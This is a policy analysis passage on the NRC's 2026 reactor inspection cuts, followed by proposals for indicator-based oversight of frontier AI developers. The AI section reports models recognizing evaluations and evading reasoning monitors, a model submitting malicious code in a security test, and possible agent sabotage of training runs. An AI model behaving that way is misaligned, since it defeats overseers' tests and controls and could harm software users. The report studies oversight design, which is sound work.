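| Indicator checks, corrective action programs and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The total falls from about 39 hours a week to 24. Part of the reduction comes from comparing the average number of samples under the old program with the minimum under the new one.

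The staff kept every subject the original program covered but gave most of them less time. They merged the procedures for flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance and plant modifications into others. The range for fire protection fell to 12–20 samples, so inspectors who had aimed for about 20 before July 2025 would aim for 12. Several emergency preparedness inspections would take place every two years instead of every year. Seven radiation procedures would become four, and inspectors could do one of them entirely from their offices.

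The staff also reduced the inspection time for boric acid corrosion, which ate through the vessel head at Davis-Besse. They cited a survey of inspectors and the industry's good performance.

Engineering inspections use specialists to look for hidden faults in the design and upkeep of safety equipment. Under the cycle that began in 2023, each site received one large team inspection of 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours every four years:

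(490 + 3 × 210) ÷ 4 = 280 hours per year

This was about a quarter of all reactor safety inspection. The staff proposed one 175-hour inspection a year, focused on recent engineering work at the site. They had found the large teams hard to schedule and thought that repeated inspections of the same subjects were becoming less useful.

They also proposed ending the regular team inspection of corrective action programs. Resident inspectors would take over its work, and a region would send a team only if it had concerns about a licensee's program.

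Resident inspectors would spend 232 fewer hours a year on their existing baseline work. They would instead help with engineering, emergency preparedness, security and operator training inspections that specialists had done. They would also be available for supplemental inspections, because NRC staff expected the regional offices to have fewer people to send. The plan depends on filling the resident posts. The NRC's assessment of the program in 2025 found seven resident offices below 90 percent staffing, though staffing had improved from previous years.

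### A higher threshold for findings

To decide whether a problem was more than minor, inspectors used to ask questions such as whether it could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". Under NRC guidance, a problem could be more than minor even if the equipment still worked.

Under the new rules, in force since May 18, 2026, a deficiency must have had some actual impact on the plant to count as more than minor. For initiating events, a deficiency that caused a scram is more than minor, but one that only might cause a scram in the future is usually minor. For safety systems, the equipment must have been unable to do its job, or the licensee must have lost its grounds for presuming that the equipment could do it; a loss of safety margin is not enough. In emergency preparedness and security, the problem must have affected the licensee's ability to respond.

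Suppose an engineer leaves an assumption out of a calculation for an emergency pump. Inspectors notice, but the pump has so much spare capacity that it clearly still works. NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* lists such omissions among the problems that often became Green findings. Under the new rules, the omission is minor, so the inspection report contains no finding.

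The result changes if the licensee has to do something to show that the pump works. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a guide for licensees by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the problem is still Green if the licensee relied on repairs, temporary measures, a revised procedure or a new analysis. Licensees therefore have a reason to argue that none of these was necessary.

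The staff had good reasons to change the old test. Its wording led inspectors to treat similar problems differently, and they could issue a Green finding for either a harmless calculation error or a disabled pump. The staff also looked at five other federal agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, and found that they generally reserved formal enforcement for serious, willful or repeated violations.

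However, requiring a problem to have had an actual impact excludes early evidence as well as trivial issues. In 2016, inspectors at Arkansas Nuclear One found procedures that would have accepted emergency pumps with no cooling water flowing to their seals and bearings. A similar discovery today would probably be classed as minor if the pumps had always had enough cooling water, even though the procedures could have missed the next cooling water failure.

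The staff added some protections after colleagues objected. An early version would have left out some cases of inoperable equipment, but the final version includes them all. With agreement from headquarters, inspectors can also write up a problem that had no actual impact if it is new, keeps recurring without effective correction, or greatly reduces a safety margin. Reports can list important entries that a licensee made in its corrective action program because of an inspection. Licensees must still correct minor violations.

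Despite these protections, the signatory for the Midwest region did not concur with King's paper, according to its sign-off sheet. The NRC has not published the written dissent on the new threshold, but Crowell summarizes a staff objection that problems could now go unnoticed until they led to more serious ones.

Inspectors also have less room to pursue unclear cases. NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) tells them to stop work on a problem if it could not be worse than Green, it is unclear whether the licensee broke a requirement, and settling that question would take more effort than it is worth. Once an inspection is over, managers must reconsider every open issue each week.

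### The Commission's changes

The Commission approved most of the paper on March 25, 2026, and made two important changes to the inspection program, which are set out in *Staff Requirements* by Herrera (2026).

First, it kept the team inspection of corrective action programs, but with a narrower scope and every three years instead of two. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright argued that a visiting team brings a "fresh perspective" that resident inspectors cannot. Crowell, Marzano and Weaver also voted to keep it (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The new team has two members instead of four and spends 105 to 121 hours at each site, according to Obadina and Siwy in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

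The other change, which made the cuts deeper, was the Commission's decision to hold the new 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year. Over twelve years, a site would have received 3,360 hours of engineering inspection under the old program and 2,100 under the staff's proposal. It will now receive 700, 79 percent less than under the old program.

Nieh and Wright wanted the three-year interval immediately. Weaver wanted yearly inspections for the first two years, and Crowell and Marzano wanted to keep yearly inspections until the NRC had reviewed the results. Three of the five commissioners had therefore voted to start with yearly inspections, but the final decision did not include yearly inspections.

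This removed one of the staff's own safeguards. The staff had given four reasons for thinking that the higher threshold and the inspection cuts together would not weaken the NRC's ability to monitor safety culture. The first was that engineering specialists would still visit every year. The others were the continued attention to corrective action, the resident inspectors, and the unchanged list of subjects to inspect.

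The Commission's changes also make the overall cut larger than the published figure. Obadina and Siwy put the engineering inspection at about 58 hours a year instead of 175, and the retained team inspection at 35 hours a year instead of none:

1,245 − 117 + 35 ≈ 1,163 hours per year

This is 42 percent below the earlier 2,018 hours, although the NRC gives the cut as 38 percent in its public explanation. The cut is about twice what the industry requested in 2018.

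The Commission told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". It also ordered more training for resident inspectors in the subjects they would take over, and allowed the staff to restore inspection if safety performance declined significantly.

### Security inspections and drills

On April 2 the Commission approved a separate overhaul of security inspection, proposed in SECY-26-0015. According to Safford, the overhaul replaces eight of the eleven security procedures. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that two yearly inspections will replace them, one of security operations and one of security performance.

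The NRC also leads force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests a plant's guards and defenses. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the agency will phase out this role by 2028. Licensees will then lead the exercises while the NRC observes.

NRC observers will still see how the guards perform, but whoever leads a drill can influence its difficulty, and a licensee has an interest in doing well. This resembles emergency preparedness, where licensees run and grade most of their own drills. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the effect in security, because the NRC keeps detailed results secret.

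### The case for less inspection

Weaver makes the main argument for the cuts, which is that the amount of inspection is supposed to depend on risk and so should fall when risk falls. Scrams, accident precursors and Greater-than-Green results have become less common, and plants have added backup equipment since Fukushima, yet the baseline program required almost as many hours in 2025 as in 2000. Plants whose performance declines would still receive supplemental inspections.

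The staff also had evidence that some inspections found little of importance. Over ten years, inspectors using the procedure for corrective action programs made 972 findings, more than under any other procedure. Only 12 were White, and resident and regional inspectors found all of those during daily work and follow-up of particular problems, not during the regular team inspection. The staff's data on operator training showed no performance problems in the areas they proposed to cut.

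Large inspections also take up licensees' time, since their engineers have to prepare documents and answer questions. Smaller teams that choose what to inspect based on a plant's recent work may find more problems per hour than large teams following a fixed plan. The staff reviewed the procedures for overlap, partly with AI tools, and some of the duplication they removed probably added little to safety.

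This is a reasonable case for some reduction, but it does not show how large the reduction should be. King acknowledges that the staff could not use the performance trends to calculate how many inspection hours were needed. The 38 percent figure is the sum of many separate judgments about procedures, and the Commission then cut further.

Inspection hours have also varied more than Weaver's comparison suggests. Crowell points out that the baseline program grew to nearly 2,400 hours per site from 2007 to 2012 before shrinking again. The large fall in Greater-than-Green findings came after that peak. This does not prove that more inspection caused the improvement, but it means the NRC has no experience of good performance at anything close to 1,163 hours, less than half the peak.

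### What less inspection could miss

The staff listed several drawbacks of their own proposals. Without large teams studying a plant's design, inspectors might miss hidden faults. Less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. Inspectors with more freedom to choose samples might become less consistent, and smaller teams would pass on less knowledge to new inspectors.

Marzano explains that a count of significant findings undervalues engineering inspections because these inspections are meant to discover how close equipment is to failing. Most of the findings have low significance because the equipment has not yet failed. The benefit comes later, when an accident begins and the equipment works. Recent inspections had found inadequate maintenance, poor testing and weak control of aging equipment.

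The interval between inspections matters a great deal for such faults. Suppose each engineering inspection has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular design fault. After six yearly inspections, the chance that the fault is still undiscovered is 26 percent (0.8⁶). With inspections every three years, there are only two in the same period, and the chance is 64 percent (0.8²). The actual chance of detection is unknown. It may be higher for a well-targeted inspection, but it would have to be much higher to make up for the longer interval.

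Crowell makes a similar argument about inspections of corrective action programs. The team inspection examines whether a licensee's whole system for finding and fixing problems works, so the number of White findings is a poor measure of the inspection's value. The higher threshold makes the inspection more important, because many problems that inspectors used to describe in public reports will now appear only in the licensee's own records.

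However, the inspection has a mixed record. The team that examined the program at Davis-Besse in 2001 overlooked the boric acid on the vessel head. Keeping the inspection preserves an independent check, but a smaller team that visits less often could easily make the same mistake.

The changes also reinforce one another. Green findings supply most of the evidence for cross-cutting issues, which the NRC revised after Davis-Besse to give more weight to safety culture. With fewer inspections and a higher threshold for findings, fewer patterns will include enough findings to qualify as cross-cutting issues. The staff expect to revise the number required. Lowering it would catch some patterns that would otherwise be missed, but patterns based on fewer findings are more likely to arise by chance.

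Marzano warned that the combined changes could turn "a proactive process into a reactive one". According to Crowell, former NRC chairman Stephen Burns accepted that the oversight process needed updating but urged the agency to make the changes carefully.

Crowell also worried about staff moving into licensing. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the NRC had focused too much on licensing new plants and too little on those already running. Experienced inspectors are hard to replace, and Crowell doubted that short training courses could make inspectors and licensing reviewers interchangeable. If many experienced inspectors leave inspection, the NRC may be unable to restore the old program quickly.

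Some of the work may pass to INPO, the industry's own safety organization. Crowell considers INPO's reviews a complement to NRC inspection, not a substitute for it. The Commission told the staff to consider after 2028 whether the NRC's agreement with INPO needs updating.

### What the 2028 review can test

The staff plan to finish a review of the new program in December 2028. The Commission also ordered a review of engineering inspections 24 months after the new version starts and a broader assessment of how the oversight cuts interact with other rule changes under the executive order.

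These reviews can measure how many hours the NRC has saved and whether the four regions now screen problems more consistently. Crowell suggested that the teams inspecting corrective action programs should also look at problems that inspectors had classed as minor. Doing so could reveal significant problems that the new threshold had kept out of inspection reports.

It will be much harder to tell whether the NRC is missing declining plants. According to the dates in Marzano's vote, the first three-year cycle of corrective action program inspections runs to the end of 2029. If the engineering inspections follow the same cycle and the NRC spreads its visits evenly, about a third of sites will not have had the new engineering inspection by December 2028. Marzano wanted a second assessment at the end of the cycle, before any decision to make the corrective action program inspection optional, but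 the Commission's decision does not mention one. A plant's decline can also take longer than one cycle to become visible. Entergy dated the decline at Arkansas Nuclear One to 2007, six years before the accident there.

The numbers are also small, with only five of 95 reactors outside Column 1 in the letters for 2025. If that number varied randomly around an average of five, it would reach ten or more about 3 percent of the time, so a count of ten would be a fairly clear warning that the average had risen. But if the true average doubled to ten, the count would still be below ten about 46 percent of the time. Because the NRC is cutting inspection at every site at once, there is also no group of plants under the old program for comparison.

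Inspectors find less when they look less, as the Union of Concerned Scientists argued about Davis-Besse, so a fall in findings would not show that the cuts were safe. For example, green findings in King's data were lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose as inspections recovered.

Changes in grading will make the comparison even harder. The NRC says that moving the more-than-minor test did not affect how it evaluates potentially Greater-than-Green findings. But it later removed two grounds for such a finding in worker radiation safety, on August 3, 2026: a compromised ability to assess radiation doses and a substantial potential for overexposure. Either one is now enough only to make a problem more than minor. Four days later, the NRC added its new screening test to the procedure for public radiation safety and revised how it grades releases and transport problems.

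Crowell wanted the staff to explain by the end of 2026 how they would measure the effects of the cuts, with examples of results that would show harm. The Commission's decision does not require this. It allows the staff to restore inspection after a "significant decline in safety performance" but does not define one, so the staff could decide what counts as a significant decline after seeing the results.

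Scrams and accident precursors would be better measures than findings, since they depend less on how hard inspectors look. The NRC also separates findings its inspectors identify from "self-revealed" ones, which come to light when equipment or plant operation is affected. If inspectors begin to miss hidden faults, more of those faults should eventually lead to self-revealed findings. The higher threshold should affect these findings less, because most of them already involve an actual impact. A rise in their number would be a warning that inspection had become inadequate, but only after equipment had begun to fail.

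## Applying indicator-triggered oversight to frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like the NRC, anyone who regulates them cannot judge safety by counting the worst accidents, because these are too rare, and must oversee companies that understand their technology better than outsiders do. Several writers have looked to nuclear power for ideas about overseeing AI, but none of the proposals described below adopts the Reactor Oversight Process itself.

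### Borrowing from nuclear and bank regulation

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Much of this literature concerns international agreements and rivalry between states. A newer group deals with domestic safety regulation, and some of these works treat the NRC as a possible blueprint. They recommend setting acceptable levels of risk in advance, requiring developers to show that they stay below them, and giving one outside body the expertise to check. They also recommend that developers report incidents, as reactor licensees do.

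Critics object to comparing AI with nuclear technology because AI is software with many uses, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) draws lessons about documentation and legal liability. It cites research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, where officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. It therefore recommends that AI developers record how they dealt with risks, as well as whether they complied with rules.

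Other proposals draw on bank supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier AI company and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal team modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* also starts from banking but includes nuclear power among the industries with well-established supervision.

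ARI's plan comes closest to the Reactor Oversight Process because it combines quarterly reports with stop-work conditions that developers set in advance. But it has no published table that converts results into a level of inspection. The part-by-part comparison below is therefore not taken from any of these proposals.

### AI oversight in December 2026

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will adopt if a model acquires them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

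Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

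Federal oversight is less predictable. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that technology leaders had complained about such ad hoc decisions and that, in response, the administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on the one that polices US securities brokers. Reactor licensees made much the same complaint about the NRC in 1994.

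Members of Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Two companies have already let in evaluators they chose themselves. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information from them.

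OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other organizations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but thought the program fell short of Altman's pledge.

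### Comparing the parts

| Part | Reactors | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported indicators | The same measures from every plant, every quarter | Incident reports, and tests that each company chooses |
| Verified data | Inspectors compare reports with plant records | Outside evaluators check some claims, on terms agreed with the company |
| Graded findings | Four colors, partly based on ΔCDF | No common grades |
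| Pre-agreed responses | The Action Matrix, which the NRC publishes | Company frameworks, which each company can revise |
| Resident inspectors | Federal employees at every site | Staff of outside organizations at Anthropic and OpenAI |

AI companies publish many test results, mostly when they release a model, but a regulator could not easily use them to track a company over time or compare it with others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to the NRC's regular assessments, because METR assessed companies as a whole and intends to do so again whether or not they release anything. ARI would go further and require quarterly filings on how far each developer has automated its own research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. Developers would also have to report any major change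 within four business days.

Agreeing on what to count may take longer than writing the law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in comments on an OpenAI policy proposal, questions the phrase "critical safety incident". In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents were reportable. AI regulators would probably need a public procedure for settling disputes about what counts, like the NRC's "frequently asked questions" process.

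Evaluators have already found reasons to check what companies report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Records of what AI agents did and how much computing power they used would be better evidence than a survey, just as a reactor's operating log is better evidence of a scram than an operator's memory.

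Outside assessors may see records that the public cannot. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result of its new access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help its competitors. The NRC also withholds its plant risk models and most security results, so oversight can be effective even when some evidence is secret. But the NRC's staff see the full evidence and can act on it, whereas nothing requires that a government official see what METR saw.

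*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how far readers can trust an audit. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The NRC's colors instead grade how serious a problem is. An AI regulator would need both kinds of grade, because a reassuring result from a shallow audit is weak evidence of safety.

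Resident inspectors and embedded AI evaluators differ most in their authority. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, gives the views of Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank regulation. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. The evaluators Amodei proposed can only investigate and report. Hill thought that if a company could choose, restrict and ignore its evaluators, they would resemble its own compliance department.

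Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These criticisms don't make METR's findings wrong, and its two critical reports suggest some independence. But an evaluator that can lose access by upsetting the company is in a weaker position than an NRC inspector.

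### A worked indicator

The following indicator and all its numbers are hypothetical. It builds on ARI's proposal to measure how much autonomous work people check. AI agents at a developer write code and change settings for training runs, the large computations that produce new models. If nobody reviews these changes, an agent's mistake or deliberate sabotage could affect the next model. The indicator measures how much of this training had full human review:

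review coverage = computing power used by runs in which people reviewed every autonomous change ÷ computing power used by all runs with autonomous changes

The regulator first has to define the terms. An autonomous change could be any change whose content an agent decided. A review would count only if a person examined the change before it took effect, with enough time and information to judge it. ARI suggests similar conditions for what it calls meaningful human oversight.

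Weighting runs by computing power makes a large difference to the coverage score. Suppose a developer carried out 500 such runs in a quarter and people fully reviewed 475 of them. Coverage is 95 percent by number of runs, but 80 percent by computing power if the other 25 runs used 20 percent of it. Weighting also makes the score harder to inflate. If every run counted equally, a developer could raise its score by adding many small, well-reviewed runs, much as a reactor licensee can raise its drill score by holding extra drills.

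The regulator then publishes the thresholds and the response to each result before any developer reports.

| Review coverage | Color | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Green | Routine checks only |
| Below 90% | White | The developer finds the causes within 30 days, and examiners check its analysis |
| Below 75% | Yellow | Examiners investigate for themselves, and the developer may not expand autonomous work |
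| Below 50% | Red | The developer suspends autonomous changes to training runs until it can review them |

The developer's 80 percent is White. Examiners now verify the data by drawing a random sample of the changes the developer recorded as reviewed and checking system logs to see whether the reviewer opened each one. If 5 percent of the recorded reviews never took place, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

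A real review can still be careless. Examiners could test for this by secretly planting harmless faults in some changes. If reviewers caught only 12 of 40 planted faults, even reviewing every change would give little protection.

The White result also starts the inspection, which goes ahead even if the developer promises to hire more reviewers. If the examiners learn that managers exempted the largest runs from review to meet a release date, the developer has to end the exemption and look for others like it. If the developer also exempted changes to the software that monitors its agents, the examiners would grade that as a separate finding.

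Chance is less of a problem here than it is for scrams, because a developer's agents might make thousands of changes in a quarter, while a reactor has a scram only every year or two. The greater problem is that coverage can fall sharply between quarterly reports. Suppose coverage is 96 percent and the amount of autonomous work doubles within a quarter, while reviewers can handle no more than before. Coverage drops to 48 percent, from Green to Red, before the next report is due. A regulator would therefore need ARI's four-day notices or direct access to the figures, and would have to let these trigger its response as well as the quarterly reports.

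### No common scale, few companies and rapid change

The NRC can compare a broken generator with frequent scrams because it can estimate how much each raises core damage frequency. AI has no equivalent scale because nobody has a tested model of how poor review of AI agents would lead to a catastrophe. As a result, nobody can say how much the annual risk rises when review coverage drops from 95 to 80 percent.

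The NRC also lacks risk estimates for emergency preparedness and security, so it relies on judgment there. An AI regulator could use judgment in the same way within one area, for example by responding to poor review of agents with closer inspection of that review. Adding up colors from different areas, as the Action Matrix does, would be much harder to justify, because only the regulator's own decision would make a Yellow for poor review equal to a Yellow for weak safeguards against biological weapons.

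There are also too few frontier AI developers to use the NRC's method of basing thresholds on what is normal for the industry. ARI's plan would cover only a handful of companies, those that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If a regulator set a threshold at the worst result among five companies, about one in six similar companies would exceed it on average. The five might also share bad habits, because they compete and face the same pressure to release models quickly. In that case, a threshold based on their normal performance would make poor practice look acceptable.

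The small number of frontier AI companies also has an advantage, since a regulator could afford a permanent team of specialists at each one, while the NRC has to spread its specialists over dozens of sites.

Historical data would not help much. The NRC could use scram data from the mid-1990s in 2000 because reactors had changed little in between. The work that AI agents do can change within months, so last year's figures may describe a different activity. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Thresholds for AI indicators should have expiry dates for the same reason.

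Grading would have to be much faster too. The NRC took more than a year to settle the color of Summer's generator finding, and an AI developer might replace the affected model in less time. An AI regulator could instead act on a preliminary grade and relax its response if the developer later proved the grade wrong.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike an emergency generator, an AI model may behave better during a test if it can tell the test from real work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated as one reason why tests shortly before release are not enough.

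Evidence from 2026 suggests that models are recognizing evaluations more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November, reported more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute met a related problem when it studied an incident from July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's security tests. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario but said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate may mean that the newer models are safer, that they recognize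 tests more easily, or both.

A simple calculation shows how far this could distort an indicator. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks, never misbehaves in a test it recognizes, and treats every other test as real:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

If the model recognizes 60 percent of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 percent. If its successor recognizes 90 percent and behaves no better, the measured rate falls to 0.2 percent. This apparent 75 percent improvement would move the indicator from White to Green if the threshold were 0.5 percent.

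Indicators for AI should therefore rely mainly on records of real work, including work models do inside the company before release. Apollo's project at OpenAI covers this kind of use. Review coverage is also less exposed to the problem, because it measures what the company's employees did. When a regulator uses a test result, it should require the developer to report how often the model appeared to recognize the test. That figure would be a minimum, since a model can recognize a test without showing it.

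### Thresholds or discretion

Wills argues that rigid rules for frontier AI would soon be out of date, and would instead give public officials broad powers to obtain information and discretion over how to use it. Developers would have to accept supervision to train models above a certain size. Supervisors might begin by spreading good safety practices among companies and later delay releases or revoke licenses if they found serious risks. They could examine dangers that no indicator covers, and companies would find it harder to prepare for questions they could not predict.

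Wills accepts that such officials may act arbitrarily or become too deferential to the companies. A longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work. Hill adds that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses.

NRC managers waited years to act on problems at the Salem nuclear plant because promises of improvement persuaded them to, which shows the risk of leaving the response to officials' discretion. An AI regulator would probably face stronger pressure to wait, because a developer could lose its lead over competitors if its release were delayed. Officials would feel that pressure most when they had to decide. If they had agreed on the response months earlier, they would not have to argue for it again then.

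Pre-agreed responses do not remove the pressure entirely, because companies would argue about definitions and grades instead, as Dominion did over Summer's generator. Whether a developer gains from delay depends on what happens while a dispute or an evaluation is still open. Under ARI's plan, a developer would normally have to halt further work if the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute, so it would lose from delay. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), government evaluators could recommend changes to a model but not block it. The developer could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline, so it would gain from delay. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of OpenAI's proposal would depend on how many evaluators the government had.

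The two approaches are compatible if examiners have more discretion to add scrutiny than to reduce it. They could add scrutiny whenever they saw a reason. To do less than the published response, they would need a senior official's approval and would have to publish the reasons, much as the NRC does when it departs from the Action Matrix. For unforeseen dangers, ARI would also let senior officials order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

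### Which lessons carry over

The NRC's fixed responses work because the agency can ultimately close a plant. Embedded evaluators have no such power. Until Congress gave a regulator authority over developers, a table like the Action Matrix would be only advice, and the choice of indicators would matter little.

Imprecise thresholds are acceptable if crossing one mainly leads to an inspection. Some of the NRC's thresholds have a weak basis, but a false alarm causes a licensee only some lost time and embarrassment and does not close the plant. AI thresholds will be even less certain. A White result should therefore lead examiners to ask questions, and the regulator should order a halt only if a result would be alarming on almost any view of the risk.

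An AI regulator would also need regular inspections that do not depend on the indicators. Reactor indicators did not detect the corrosion at Davis-Besse and seldom gave the first sign of trouble at other plants. AI indicators would probably miss more, because nobody yet knows which small failures come before large ones. The NRC could cite 25 years of improving results when it cut its inspections in 2026, but AI developers have no comparable record to justify starting with little inspection.
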